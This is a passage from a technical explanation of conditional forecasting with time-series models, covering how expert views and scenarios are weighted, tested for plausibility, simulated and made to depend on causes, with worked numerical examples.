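An expert can also disagree with the model without having any new information. Suppose growth today is 3. The model multiplies it by 0.8 each period and forecasts 1.92 for T+2, while an expert who sees the same figure but thinks the factor is 0.9 forecasts 2.43. If the model's coefficient is right, the difference of 0.51 is unrelated to the coming disturbances and the gain should be zero. The expert's opinion is useful only if the coefficient might be wrong. In that case it is evidence about the coefficient, so it should also affect forecasts made on other dates.

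With a long enough record, the forecaster can estimate the gain without choosing Omega or c by regressing the model's past forecast errors on the past differences between the view and the model's forecast. The slope is the estimate. A slope near zero means the source's disagreements with the model have contained little information. To revise forecasts for other dates and series, the forecaster needs a separate regression for each, because the view's error may be correlated with them too.

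### Experts who agree with one another

Experts can also duplicate one another's information. If two views each have error variance 0.82 and their errors have correlation ρ, the error variance of their average is 0.82 (1 + ρ)/2. This is 0.41 if the errors are independent. If the correlation is 0.8, it is 0.738, only a tenth less than with one expert. When both experts report 2 for T+2, the forecast has mean 1.6 and variance 0.328 if their errors are independent, and mean 1.38 and variance 0.509 if the correlation is 0.8.

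Treating correlated errors as independent does more harm as the panel grows. If twenty experts' errors were independent, their average would have error variance 0.041, and the model would have almost no influence on the forecast. With a correlation of 0.8, the error variance is 0.664, only slightly lower than with two experts. The forecaster can enter all twenty views, with 0.82 on the diagonal of Omega and 0.656 everywhere else, or enter the average as a single view with variance 0.664. Both methods give the same forecast when the experts are equally accurate and equally correlated.

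When experts differ in accuracy, the best combination can give one of them a negative weight. Suppose the second of two experts has an error variance of 1.64 instead of 0.82, and the correlation between their errors is still 0.8. The combination with the smallest error variance gives the first expert a weight of 1.18 and the second a weight of −0.18, because the second expert's report mainly helps to estimate the error they share. Small mistakes in the estimated correlation change these weights a lot, so equal or non-negative weights are probably safer when the track record is short.

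### Testing for conflict

The same quantities provide a test of whether the views are compatible with the model. If the model and Omega are both right, the surprise v − C m is Gaussian with mean zero and covariance S + Omega. Its squared distance from zero, measured in units of its own uncertainty, is

D = (v − C m)' (S + Omega)⁻¹ (v − C m)

D follows a chi-squared distribution, the distribution of a sum of squared independent standard normal variables, with as many degrees of freedom as there are views. For the exact view of 2 at T+2, D is 4/1.64 = 2.44. The probability of a value at least this large, called the p-value, is about 0.12. For the noisy view, D is 4/2.46 = 1.63 and the p-value is about 0.20. Neither is strong evidence of a conflict with the model.

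Clarida and Coyle had this kind of test in mind for the filter's covariance matrix. Guerrero and Peña (2000), in *Linear Combination of Restrictions and Forecasts in Time Series Analysis*, derive the statistic for exact conditions and recommend checking it before combining a forecast with outside information. When the condition is the next observation, the statistic becomes a standard check on whether new data fit the model. Maih notes that a forecaster can compute the same statistic for a dynamic general equilibrium model to check whether the model's dynamics conflict with the conditions.

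Guerrero and Peña's example is a quarterly series in which each value is half the previous one plus a disturbance with variance 1. The latest value is 0.37, so the model expects the next four quarters to total 0.35, with a variance of 9.83. For a budget that fixes the total at 3, the statistic is 0.72, well within the normal range. For a budget of 5, it is 2.20, with a p-value of 0.14, which is not significant at the 10 percent level either. Guerrero and Peña report a significant 3.25 for that budget, but 3.25 is the value for a budget of 6.

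Views that are each plausible can conflict with the model when combined. Suppose someone fixes growth in the three-step example at 1.5 for T+1 and −1.5 for T+2. Tested separately, the views have p-values of 0.13 and 0.24. Together they require a disturbance of 1.5 followed by one of −2.7, so D is 1.5² + 2.7² = 9.54. With two degrees of freedom, the joint p-value is 0.008.

The thesis *Some Advances in Restricted Forecasting Theory for Multiple Time Series* splits the joint test into single tests to help locate a conflict. One way to do this is with the Kalman filter, which processes the views one at a time. Dividing each view's squared surprise by its variance given the earlier views produces terms that add up to D. Processing T+1 first gives 2.25 for the T+1 view and 7.29 for the T+2 view, so most of the conflict seems to come from T+2. Processing T+2 first gives 1.37 for T+2 and 8.17 for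 T+1, so most of it seems to come from T+1. The conflict comes from the sharp reversal that the two views imply together, and the test alone cannot show which view is wrong.

The result also depends on what the forecaster assumes about Omega and c. A large enough Omega makes any view pass, so the forecaster should choose Omega before seeing the result. If c is not zero, the variance in the test should be S + Omega + 2c. In the news case this is 0.82 instead of 2.46, so D for the view of 2 rises to 4.88 and the p-value falls to 0.03. An expert who had used all the model's information would rarely disagree with the model by that much. A view copied from the model always has D = 0, so passing the test doesn't show that a view is informative.

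The chi-squared distribution also assumes the model's parameters are known. When the forecaster has estimated them from a short sample, S is too small and the test rejects correct views too often. The thesis derives a version of the test that allows for estimated parameters.

### Other measures of plausibility

For exact views, D is also the smallest sum of squared shocks that satisfies the views in the method of Doan, Litterman and Sims, with each shock measured in standard deviations. In the example, the shocks are 0.976 at T+1 and 1.220 at T+2, and their squares add up to 2.44. The method therefore finds the most likely path and also measures how unusual the conditions are. For a noisy view, the sum also includes the squared view error divided by Omega.

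Antolin-Diaz and colleagues propose a measure based on the whole distribution, the relative entropy of the conditioned forecast from the original one. If a view gives k future quantities a stated mean r and covariance Omega, the formula is

KL = ½ (r − C m)' S⁻¹ (r − C m) + ½ [tr(S⁻¹ Omega) − k − ln det(S⁻¹ Omega)]

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and det is the determinant. The first term measures the shift in the mean and equals half of D for an exact view. The second measures the change in uncertainty. A stated distribution of N(2, 0.82) at T+2 gives 1.22 + 0.10 = 1.32. For an exact view the second term is infinite, so only the first is useful for comparing exact scenarios.

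It is hard to tell whether 1.32 is large, so Antolin-Diaz and colleagues convert the measure into the bias of a coin. The converted number is the probability of heads, κ, for which a fair coin differs from the biased one by the same relative entropy over d flips, where d is the number of future shocks:

κ = ½ (1 + √(1 − exp(−2 KL/d)))

A κ near 0.5 means that the shocks look ordinary, and a κ near 1 means that the scenario distorts them heavily.

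Hauzenberger and Pfarrhofer apply both measures to their oil-price scenarios, which shift the mean price but keep the model's variance. When any combination of shocks may produce the price path, the relative entropy is 6.5 for the moderate scenario and 11.2 for the severe one. When only the oil-price shock may produce it, the relative entropy rises to 25.7 and 45.7, and that shock has to be about six standard deviations in the first quarter. Yet κ stays between 0.56 and 0.65 throughout, which looks reassuring.

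The chi-squared test is much less reassuring. With the variance unchanged, the relative entropy is half the squared distance D, so a relative entropy of 11.2 corresponds to a D of 22.4. Even with five degrees of freedom, the p-value is about 0.0004. The two measures differ because κ spreads the distortion over all the shocks in the system. With 37 series, ten structural shocks and 20 quarters, there are (37 + 10) × 20 = 940 shocks, and the scenario hardly affects most of them.

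The forecast horizon alone can change κ a good deal. If the view at T+2 shifts the mean to 2 and keeps the variance, κ is 0.87 with a horizon of three periods and 0.64 with a horizon of 30, although the view and its effect are the same. So κ is suitable for ranking scenarios within one model and horizon, but a value near 0.5 is not evidence that a particular view is plausible.

*Scenario Synthesis and Macroeconomic Risk* (Adrian, Giannone and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that doesn't depend on the number of shocks. Someone draws an outcome from either the scenario's distribution or the model's, with equal probability, and an observer who knows both distributions calculates the probability that it came from each. The expected misclassification rate is the average probability that the observer gives to the wrong distribution. It is 0.5 if the distributions are identical and near zero if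 they barely overlap. For growth at T+2, shifting the mean to 2 without changing the variance gives a rate of 0.30.

When the forecast is a set of simulated outcomes, they also calculate how many equally weighted outcomes the reweighted set is equivalent to. In the same example, 10,000 simulated paths would be equivalent to about 870, or about 9 percent of the original number, because most of the weight goes to the few paths with high growth.

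Adrian and colleagues use these comparisons to look for risks that the scenarios leave out. They add an artificial, very spread-out scenario to the Federal Reserve staff's scenarios and find the mixture that best matches a statistical forecast of growth. If the artificial scenario gets a lot of weight, the staff's set is probably incomplete. In their case study, the sets from December 2007 and December 2018 both lacked a very negative scenario. A set of views can conflict with a model by being too mild, and checking how far each view is from the forecast would not detect this.

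### When a view fails the test

If a sincere judgement fails the test, the error may be in the model, the view or Omega. The forecaster should ask what the source knows that is missing from the model. A new tax or a closed shipping route would be a good reason to keep the view. Without such a reason, it may be better to increase Omega or drop the view.

When the view is right and the model is not, combining them by the usual formula may not help. If the test rejects a condition that the forecaster still believes, Guerrero and Peña interpret the rejection as a possible sign of structural change. Their example is a production index whose average monthly growth over the next year is known in advance. If a permanent change in level will take effect at the start of the year, the forecaster can estimate it as the known average minus the model's average forecast and add it to each month's forecast.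 The test statistic is then zero by construction, so the test can no longer provide evidence for or against the change.

A low p-value is no reason to reject an adverse stress scenario, because regulators deliberately make such scenarios severe and choose them far from historical averages. *Scenario Analysis with Multivariate Bayesian Machine Learning Models* (2025) imposes the Federal Reserve's 2024 stress-test scenarios for unemployment, inflation and the ten-year interest rate. The baseline scenario, drawn from professional forecasts, roughly coincides with the models' unconditional forecasts in most cases, while the adverse one leads to very different forecasts.

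The distance is still useful for checking whether a scenario is severe where the designer intended. In the three-step example, growth of −4 at T+2 has a D of 9.76. Adding growth of −3.2 at T+3 doesn't change D, because −3.2 is the model's forecast after −4. Adding a full recovery to 0 at T+3 instead raises D to 20.0, so the rebound is slightly more extreme than the recession. A designer who only meant to specify a deep recession could leave T+3 free.

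A large distance also makes the rest of the forecast less reliable. The regression coefficients in the gain come mainly from ordinary times, and applying them to an extreme scenario means assuming that they still hold in conditions the data may never have covered. Maih makes a similar point about keeping a model's parameters fixed when conditions are far from past experience.

### Why the update believes wild views

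The Gaussian update gives a view the same weight however large this distance is, because the gain depends only on the covariances. Suppose someone types 20 instead of 2 for the noisy view at T+2. D is then 163, which should never happen in practice, but the view still gets two thirds of the weight. The forecast moves to 13.3, and its variance stays at 0.547.

Giving the whole system fatter tails solves only part of the problem, because the means still move in proportion to the gap between the view and the forecast. West points out that if the joint distribution is a Student-t, an exact view further from the forecast leaves more uncertainty about everything else. With k degrees of freedom and one exact view, the remaining scale matrix is the Gaussian one multiplied by (k + D)/(k + 1), where D is the squared distance between the view and its forecast, divided by the forecast's squared scale.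 For k = 5, the multiplier is 1.24 for a view of 2 at T+2 and 4.49 for a view of 6.

To discount wild views, the forecaster has to allow for the possibility that the source is badly wrong. For example, the view's error might have variance 0.82 with probability 90 percent and variance 82 with probability 10 percent. The update then has two parts. It calculates the Gaussian forecast for each variance and averages the two, weighting each by how probable it is given the view:

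| View at T+2 | Mean at T+2, Gaussian error | Mean at T+2, error that may be very large |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.67 | 1.87 |
| 6 | 4.00 | 0.28 |

A view of 2 has almost the same effect as before. A view of 6 moves the forecast less than a view of 2 does, because the probability that the source has made a large error is now 96 percent.

This treatment suits judgements, typing errors and surveys, but not stress scenarios, because it would discount the severity that the regulator prescribed. It also assumes that the view is more likely to be wildly wrong than the model is. If the model's disturbances have the fatter tails, an extreme view gets more weight as it moves away from the forecast. The forecast is also no longer Gaussian and is harder to calculate. Ten views, each of which may have a small or a large error, give 1,024 combinations to average.

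## How are whole future paths simulated, and at what cost?

A mean and a variance for each date are enough to draw a band around a forecast, but some probabilities also depend on how the values at different dates move together. Examples are the probability of a recession, often defined as two consecutive quarters of falling output, and the probability that a portfolio loses a third of its value at some point in the next five years.

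In the three-step example without views, growth has a 50 percent chance of being below average at each date. The chance that it is below average at all three dates is 28 percent because the dates are positively correlated. If they were independent, the chance would be 12.5 percent, although the bands would be the same. If the states were returns, the chance of losing more than 4 in total would be 10.5 percent, compared with 3.2 percent under independence.

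Waggoner and Zha point out that their 68 percent bands hold for each date separately, not for the whole horizon. In the example, the probability that growth stays inside its band at all three dates is only about 41 percent.

The smoother's covariances give the exact variance of a total over several quarters, but there is no convenient formula for the chance of two bad quarters in a row somewhere in the next twenty. To estimate that chance, the forecaster draws thousands of paths from the conditioned distribution and calculates the share that contain the event. With 10,000 independent paths, an estimated probability of 10 percent has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points.

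### Drawing the path backward

Carter and Kohn's simulation smoother of 1994 reuses most of the Kalman smoother:

1. Run the Kalman filter forward through the views and store the mean and covariance of the state at each date.
2. Draw the state at the last date from its filtered distribution.
3. Go back one date and draw x(t) from a Gaussian distribution with mean x(t|t) + J [x(t+1) − x(t+1|t)] and covariance P(t|t) − J P(t+1|t) J', where x(t+1) is the value from the previous draw.
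4. Repeat step 3 until the first date.

The sampler uses the smoother's coefficient J, but applies it to a drawn value of the next state instead of a revised mean. Given that value, later views add no information about x(t), so the sampler needs only the filter's output.

This example simulates one path under the noisy view that growth at T+2 will be 2, with Omega = 0.82, using the standard normal values 1, −1 and 0.5. The filter's distribution for T+3 has mean 1.067 and variance 1.350, so the first draw is 1.067 + 1.162 = 2.23. At T+2, J is 0.324, so the mean is 1.333 + 0.324 × 1.162 = 1.71. The variance is 0.405, and the draw is 1.07. At T+1, the mean is 0.488 × 1.07 = 0.52, the variance is 0.610, and the draw is 0.91. The simulated path from T+1 to T+3 is (0.91, 1.07, 2.23).

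In a vector autoregression with several lags, the state at t+1 contains most of the state at t, so only the oldest lag remains uncertain. The covariance matrix in step 3 is then mostly zeros, and the program has to draw only the uncertain part.

### Correcting an ordinary path

Durbin and Koopman's method of 2002 starts from a path that ignores the views and then corrects it:

1. Simulate the model forward in the ordinary way to get a path z⁺.
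2. Simulate the views that would go with this path, v⁺ = C z⁺ + ξ⁺, drawing the error ξ⁺ from its distribution with covariance Omega.
3. Add the gain times v − v⁺ to the path.

Suppose the ordinary simulation gives the path (0.5, −0.4, 1.0) and the simulated view error is 0.3. The simulated view is then −0.4 + 0.3 = −0.1, 2.1 below the actual view of 2. The gain for the noisy view is (0.325, 0.667, 0.533). Adding 2.1 times the gain to the path gives (1.18, 1.00, 2.12), which is a draw from the conditioned distribution.

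The method works because subtracting the gain times the simulated view from the simulated path leaves a random draw of the remainder, the part of the forecast that is independent of the view. Adding the gain times the actual view then gives the corrected path the right conditional mean. An exact view has no error to draw, so every corrected path passes through the stated value. With an exact view, the same ordinary path becomes (1.67, 2, 2.92).

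Forgetting to simulate the error of a noisy view makes the bands too narrow. In the example, the variance at T+2 would be 0.182 instead of 0.547, and nothing in the output would look obviously wrong.

If the model's parameters are fixed, a forecaster can reuse the remainders for a different view. To change the view from 2 to −4, the forecaster subtracts 6 times the gain from every path. The second scenario takes almost no extra computation, and the difference between the two scenarios contains no simulation noise.

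In a large model, the program usually gets the correction from the Kalman smoother instead of storing the gain. It smooths the actual views and the simulated views separately, then computes

path = smoothed mean given the actual views + z⁺ − smoothed mean given the simulated views

### A second pass with too much data

Both smoothing passes have to use views of the same quantities at the same dates. Todd Clark had trouble with this when he tried to reproduce the forecasts of Doan, Litterman and Sims with a Kalman smoother. His point forecasts matched theirs, but his bands were too narrow. He discussed the problem with Tom Doan, who developed the software he was using, in the forum thread *conditional forecasts from VAR via Kalman Filter and DLM*.

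Doan traced the problem to the program's second pass, which conditioned on the complete simulated data. His example has six series over twelve quarters, with conditions on the level of American output in two quarters. The first pass uses those two values, but the faulty second pass used all 72 simulated values. A vector autoregression has no measurement error, so smoothing a complete simulated path returns the same path. The last two terms of the formula therefore cancel, and every draw equals the smoothed mean.

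In the three-step example with an exact view of 2, this error would produce the path (0.976, 2, 1.6) every time. Clark's bands still had some width because he used new coefficients for each path, but they didn't include the uncertainty about future shocks. For the second pass, Doan's corrected code copies the simulated values of output for the two conditioned quarters and marks everything else as missing.

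Clark had already worked around the problem by giving the unconditioned series an extremely large measurement error variance. This widened the bands to the right size, presumably because the extra data then had no effect on the second pass.

Comparing the variance of the simulated paths at each date with the smoother's variance would catch both this mistake and an omitted view error. For fixed parameters, the two should match up to simulation error. With 10,000 independent paths, the standard error of the simulated variance is about 1.4 percent of the true variance.

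### Solving for the whole path at once

Chan and Jeliazkov's precision sampler of 2009 draws all the dates together. It uses the path's precision matrix, whose non-zero entries lie in a band around the diagonal. For the noisy view, the matrix is

| Precision | x(T+1) | x(T+2) | x(T+3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(T+1) | 1.64 | −0.8 | 0 |
| x(T+2) | −0.8 | 2.86 | −0.8 |
| x(T+3) | 0 | −0.8 | 1 |

The sampler factors the precision matrix as L L', where L is lower triangular. It then draws a vector u of independent standard normal values, solves L' d = u, and adds d to the conditioned mean. L is zero outside the precision matrix's narrow band, so the program doesn't need to compute or store those entries.

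With the three random values from the backward sampler, the equations are

0.861 d₃ = 1

1.571 d₂ − 0.509 d₃ = −1

1.281 d₁ − 0.625 d₂ = 0.5

Solving from the top down gives 1.162, −0.260 and 0.264. Adding the conditioned means of 1.067, 1.333 and 0.650 gives 2.23, 1.07 and 0.91, the same path as before. The two methods do the same arithmetic here, because dividing 0.509 by 1.571 gives the smoother's coefficient of 0.324.

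Chan and colleagues apply the sampler to vector autoregressions, where it works directly with the future series instead of a state vector padded with lags. Exact views on individual values make the problem smaller because the sampler draws only the remaining values.

A view about a total over many dates links every date in the total to every other, which fills in zeros that the banded sampler relies on in the precision matrix. The forecaster can avoid this by leaving the view out of the matrix, drawing a path with the banded sampler, and then correcting the path for the view with Durbin and Koopman's method.

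### Counting the operations

Each period, the Kalman filter multiplies and inverts matrices whose size is the dimension of the state, so with k state entries and h forecast periods, its work grows like h k³. The dense method stacks n series over h periods in one dense covariance matrix with nh rows, and factoring that matrix takes work that grows like (nh)³. Doubling the horizon therefore doubles the filter's work but multiplies the dense method's by eight. Doubling the number of series multiplies both by eight.

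The banded precision matrix also has nh rows, but the work of factoring it grows with the number of rows times the square of the bandwidth. The bandwidth depends on the number of series and lags, not on the horizon, so the work is again linear in the horizon.

For a model with 40 series, two lags and 30 periods, the state has 80 entries and the stacked vector has 1,200. Ignoring constant factors, the filter needs about 15 million multiplications, the banded method about 17 million, and the dense method 1.7 billion. With more lags, the banded method becomes more efficient relative to a filter that treats its matrices as full. The band widens roughly in proportion to the number of lags, so the banded method's work grows roughly with the square of that number, while the filter's work grows with the cube.

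Banbura and colleagues compare the recursive method with the algorithm of Waggoner and Zha, which draws the stacked future shocks directly. That algorithm inverts a matrix with one row per condition and decomposes another with one row for each series in each period. The largest matrix the recursive method inverts has one row per element of the state vector, however many conditions there are.

In 1998, Waggoner and Zha used six monthly series over four years, which gave a matrix with 288 rows. The computation took about 13 hours on a 266 MHz Pentium II, and they reported that decomposing this matrix again for every draw was the demanding part.

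Parallel processors can reduce the running time further. The filter normally has to finish one period before it starts the next, but a program can combine the steps for neighbouring periods, then combine those pairs, and so on. With enough processors, 30 periods take about five rounds of combining and five of passing results back, though the total arithmetic increases. This helps most when the horizon is long and the forecaster needs few paths. With thousands of paths, it is simpler to give each processor its own share of them.

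### Does conditioning cost more than ordinary simulation?

Van Beek writes that the computation his method requires grows linearly with the number of periods and cubically with the number of variables. He adds that ordinary simulation without views scales the same way if the correlations between the variables change over time and require a new factorisation in each period. How close the two are in practice depends on how much of the computation the forecaster can reuse.

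For the model with 40 series, with its parameters fixed, an ordinary path needs about 140,000 multiplications, mostly to apply the lag coefficients 30 times. Conditioning on a path for one series adds a few tens of millions of multiplications, done once, to run the filter and calculate the gain. Each simulated path is then corrected by multiplying a gain matrix with 1,200 rows and 30 columns by the 30 differences between actual and simulated views. This takes 36,000 multiplications, about a quarter of the number needed for the path itself. With 10,000 paths, the one-off work is only a few percent of the total, so conditioning adds only modestly to the computation.

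If each path has its own parameters, as in most Bayesian forecasts, the one-off work must be repeated for every path. Ordinary simulation then takes about 200,000 multiplications per path, including one factorisation of the shocks' covariance matrix. The filter alone takes 15 million, more than 70 times as many.

Van Beek's condition, that the covariance of the shocks changes every period, removes most of this gap. Ordinary simulation then needs 30 factorisations, or about 2 million multiplications per path. The ratio falls to between 7 and 8 and does not grow with the horizon or the number of series. The claim is therefore correct about orders of growth under this condition, which suits his model because the covariances of asset returns can vary over time. It is too optimistic for a vector autoregression with constant covariances and new parameters for each path.

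### How long the methods take

Chan and colleagues timed four methods on simulated data with 300 observations. They fixed the entire future paths of one, three or five series at their simulated values, and kept 25,000 draws after discarding 10,000. They used MATLAB on an ordinary desktop computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. The table gives the range of times in seconds across these three cases.

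| Series | Periods | Lags | Banded precision | Kalman-based | Stacked shocks | Dense covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 2 | 2–3 | 9 | 6–7 | 10–12 |
| 15 | 20 | 2 | 22–24 | 50–51 | 71–88 | 141–174 |
| 40 | 30 | 2 | 291–338 | 405–419 | 1,554–1,873 | no figure |
| 40 | 30 | 4 | 799–937 | 1,260–1,375 | 3,066–3,340 | no figure |

The Kalman-based method is Banbura and colleagues' method with Durbin and Koopman's smoother. The stacked-shocks method is Jarociński's faster version of Waggoner and Zha's method. The last column gives times for Antolin-Diaz and colleagues' method. These times partly reflect a built-in MATLAB function that decomposes the covariance matrix again.

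The banded method was the fastest in every case, and it got faster as the number of fixed series rose, because fewer values remained to draw. The stacked method mostly got slower, because it had more conditions to satisfy. But the differences in running time were much smaller than the differences in operation counts. For 40 series and two lags, the stacked method took about four times as long as the Kalman-based one, despite needing about a hundred times as many operations, and for eight series it was faster. Numerical libraries handle a few large matrices efficiently, while a loop over many small ones has overhead at each step, which probably explains much of the discrepancy.

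With 40 series and two lags, the banded method was only 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as the Kalman-based method, taking roughly 12 to 14 milliseconds per retained path instead of 16 or 17. These times exclude drawing the model's parameters, a step that is the same for all four methods, so the saving is a smaller percentage of total running time. A forecaster who already has a working Kalman smoother has little reason to replace it for a model of this size.

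The comparison covers only exact views. A noisy view about a single value adds to only one diagonal entry of the precision matrix, so it should not slow the banded method much.

### Sampling when the views are ranges

Range views, which require a quantity to lie between two limits, need an extra step because the conditioned distribution is no longer Gaussian. Waggoner and Zha use accept–reject sampling, which simulates ordinary paths and keeps those that satisfy every range. If growth at T+2 must lie between 1 and 3 in the three-step example, the sampler keeps about one path in five.

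In their 1998 working paper, they required the American federal funds rate to stay within two percentage points of its actual yearly averages from 1981 to 1984. About 60,000 of 400,000 paths qualified, or about 15 percent. Chan and colleagues cite a lower share from the version published in 1999, where 8,000 of 185,000 draws satisfied the conditions, or about 4 percent.

Waggoner and Zha saved time by simulating ten sets of shocks for each draw of the parameters, since drawing parameters took about 95 times as long as drawing shocks. The whole run took 3.6 hours. They calculated that the same accuracy would have taken at least 6 hours with one set of shocks per parameter draw, and about 36 hours for events with a very small probability.

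Accept–reject sampling quickly becomes impractical as the number of ranges grows. The stress-test application of Chan and colleagues restricts inflation to a range in each of 13 quarters. If each range had a 50% chance of holding given the earlier ones, only one path in 8,192 would be accepted on average.

Andersson and colleagues avoid rejections with a Gibbs sampler, which draws one quantity at a time given the current values of all the others. Each draw comes from a one-dimensional normal distribution cut off at the range's limits. But successive paths resemble one another, especially when the quantities are highly correlated, so a given number of paths may contain less information than the same number of independent paths.

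Chan and colleagues instead use minimax tilting, which Botev published in 2017. It is still an accept–reject method, but it draws proposals from a distribution whose mean is shifted towards the permitted region. This helps when a condition is unlikely. For example, if growth at T+2 must exceed 4, which has a probability of 0.09 percent under the model, ordinary accept–reject sampling needs about 1,100 tries for each success.

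If the proposals come from a normal distribution with mean 4 and the model's variance of 1.64, half of them exceed 4. But proposals far above 4 are too common relative to the model, so the sampler accepts a value x above 4 only with probability exp(−4(x − 4)/1.64). Overall, it accepts about 12 percent of proposals.

The acceptance rate depends on the largest ratio of the model's density to the proposal's density within the permitted region. Shifting the proposal's mean to 4 makes this maximum as small as possible, hence the "minimax" in the name. Botev's full method chooses a shift for many dimensions at once and proposes only values that satisfy the ranges, so it typically accepts a high share of them.

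Chan and colleagues make the problem smaller by tilting only the quantities with ranges. Once the sampler has drawn those, it treats their values as exact views and draws the rest with the banded method. In a model with 31 series and 13 quarters, the difficult step involves 13 values instead of 403.

For 1,000 draws from an eight-series model with two lags and 20 periods, this took 2, 5 and 8 seconds with ranges on one, three and five series, while the Gibbs sampler took 3, 9 and 21 seconds. Successive Gibbs draws were about as informative as those of the other methods in this test, so speed was the main difference. The Gibbs sampler was slightly faster for a model with 15 series, four lags and one restricted series, taking 6 seconds against 7.

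Accept–reject sampling is far slower than tilting or Gibbs sampling, but the reported times leave the size of the gap unclear. The introduction of the published article gives 80 minutes for in-sample and 459 minutes for out-of-sample forecasts from a small model with one range constraint. The simulation section gives 2,542 minutes for the eight-series model with one constraint, compared with 62 seconds for tilting and 70 seconds for the Gibbs sampler. The article does not explain how the two sets of times for accept–reject sampling are related.

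The test was also unusually difficult for accept–reject sampling. In each of 20 periods, the ranges extended only 0.1 on either side of a recent average, while the shocks in the simulated data typically had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Even under favourable assumptions, at most about one path in 4,000 would stay inside the ranges. Accept–reject sampling may be adequate when there are only a few, wide ranges.

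### Uncertain parameters

When a Bayesian forecaster has a sample of parameter values instead of a single estimate, van Beek simulates one conditioned path for each. The spread of the paths then reflects both the future shocks and the uncertainty about the parameters. Banbura and colleagues do the same in four steps:

1. Draw the parameters from their posterior distribution, which combines the data with prior beliefs.
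2. Draw the states with a simulation smoother, given the views.
3. Draw the measurement errors of the series without views, given the errors of the series with views.
4. Combine the states and errors into paths for the observables.

The third step matters in a factor model when the measurement errors of different series are correlated, and it disappears in a vector autoregression.

If the forecaster only wants means and variances, it is more efficient to calculate both exactly for each set of parameters and combine them by the laws of total mean and variance, as van Beek does, than to simulate future paths.

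In the earlier example with a persistence of either 0.7 or 0.9 and an exact view of 2 at T+2, uncertainty about the persistence accounts for only 0.04 of the variance of 1.04 at T+3. The sampling error in an average over simulated paths depends on the full 1.04, while the error in an average of exact means depends only on the 0.04, so averaging exact means needs 1/26 as many parameter draws for the same accuracy.

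### Should the view change the parameters too?

Both procedures draw parameters from their distribution given past data and then impose the view. Waggoner and Zha call the resulting forecast distribution incorrect because the parameter draws ignore the view. If the view is information about the future, it is also information about the parameters, so parameter values that make the view likely should get more weight.

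For Gaussian views, each parameter draw gets a weight proportional to the density of v under that draw's forecast, which is normal with mean C m and covariance S + Omega. In the example, the state at T+2 has a variance of 1.49 when persistence is 0.7 and 1.81 when it is 0.9. The table shows how reweighting changes the forecast for T+3 after an exact view at T+2.

| View at T+2 | Weight on 0.9 | Mean at T+3, equal weights | Mean at T+3, reweighted | Variance, equal weights | Variance, reweighted |
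|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.04 | 1.04 |
| 6 | 88% | 4.80 | 5.26 | 1.36 | 1.15 |

An ordinary view hardly changes the weights. A view of 6 is strong evidence for the higher persistence, and ignoring that evidence makes the forecast for T+3 too low and its band too wide.

Reweighting existing draws works well when the weights are fairly even. In the second row, 10,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 6,300 equally weighted ones. With many parameters and an extreme view, a handful of draws can have almost all the weight, which makes the estimates unreliable.

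Waggoner and Zha use a Gibbs sampler that avoids this problem. It draws a future path given the current parameters and the conditions, adds that path to the historical data, and draws new parameters from the longer data set. The sampler repeats these steps many times and discards the early draws. In a footnote, Banbura and colleagues mention the option of using simulated paths to redraw the parameters in this way. The sampler has to run again for every new scenario, whereas reweighting can reuse one stored sample of parameters.

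Accept–reject sampling for ranges automatically reweights the parameters, provided that each parameter draw gets the same number of attempts, because parameters that make the range more likely produce more accepted paths. A program that keeps trying until each parameter draw has one accepted path does not reweight the parameters.

Most forecasters leave the adjustment out, according to Chan and colleagues, who also omit it because they are studying how much computation it takes to draw paths. Clark's program left it out too.

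Waggoner and Zha show that parameter uncertainty can shift a forecast as well as widen it. They forecast from December 1980, conditioning on interest rates over the next four years. With the parameters fixed at their maximum likelihood estimates, the model predicted a much deeper recession in 1982 than occurred. When they used their Gibbs sampler to allow for parameter uncertainty, the forecast was considerably closer to the outcome. Because this comparison is between fixed and uncertain parameters, it does not show how much of the shift came from the conditions' effect on the parameters. With an informative prior, allowing for parameter uncertainty mostly changed the width of the bands.

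As with the estimate of the current state, how to treat the parameter weights depends on where the view comes from. A survey forecast should change the weights, but a bank that tests its loans on a regulator's prescribed path has good reason to leave them alone. The weights should also change if the question is what the economy would probably look like if growth turned out to be 6, because that outcome is more likely in an economy where growth is persistent.

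## Does a view say what caused the future it describes?

A view describes what will happen but not why. Suppose an economy has two independent structural shocks, each with variance 1, that affect inflation and output in the same quarter:

inflation = 0.6 × demand shock + 0.8 × supply shock

output = 0.5 × demand shock − 0.5 × supply shock

Inflation and output are measured here as deviations from the forecast. A positive demand shock raises both, while a positive supply shock, such as a jump in energy costs, raises inflation and lowers output.

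The covariance between inflation and output is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and inflation has variance 1, so an exact view that inflation will be 1 lowers expected output by 0.10. But expected output rises by 0.83 if the demand shock alone produces the inflation, and falls by 0.63 if the supply shock alone does.

| Cause of the inflation | Demand shock | Supply shock | Output | Sum of squared shocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
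| Not specified | 0.60 | 0.80 | −0.10 | 1.00 |
| Demand alone | 1.67 | 0 | 0.83 | 2.78 |
| Supply alone | 0 | 1.25 | −0.63 | 1.56 |

Conditioning gives the first row, which shows what else is likely if we see inflation of 1. A government that plans to raise its spending until inflation reaches 1 needs the second row, which shows what will happen if someone causes that inflation. If it used the first row, it would get even the direction of output wrong.

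### The smallest shocks that fit

The first row has the smallest sum of squared shocks of any combination that produces inflation of 1. Conditioning on any exact view has this property, as in the method of Doan, Litterman and Sims. Antolin-Diaz and colleagues write the mean of the conditioned shocks as

D⁺ (v − C m)

where D is the matrix that converts future shocks into the viewed quantities, and D⁺ is its pseudo-inverse.

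With a single view, this formula divides the surprise among the shocks in proportion to how much of the viewed quantity's variance each one causes. Supply shocks cause 64 percent of the variance of inflation in the example, so the formula attributes 0.64 of the inflation of 1 to them and 0.36 to demand shocks. The same rule divides the surprise in a view about a later date among the disturbances leading up to that date, as in the three-step example.

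The conditioned mean therefore combines the causes, weighting each by how important it has usually been. When the causes move another series in opposite directions, as they do output here, their combined effect on it can be close to zero. The standard deviation of output falls only from 0.71 to 0.70, so we learn little about output from high inflation unless we also know its cause.

### Structural scenarios

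A structural scenario adds the cause to the view. As Antolin-Diaz and colleagues define it, the forecaster fixes the path of one or more series and names the driving shocks, which may deviate from their usual distribution to produce that path. All other shocks keep their usual distribution, with mean zero and variance one. This requirement on the other shocks is a stated-distribution view, so the forecaster can stack it with the view about the path and use the formula from the earlier section.

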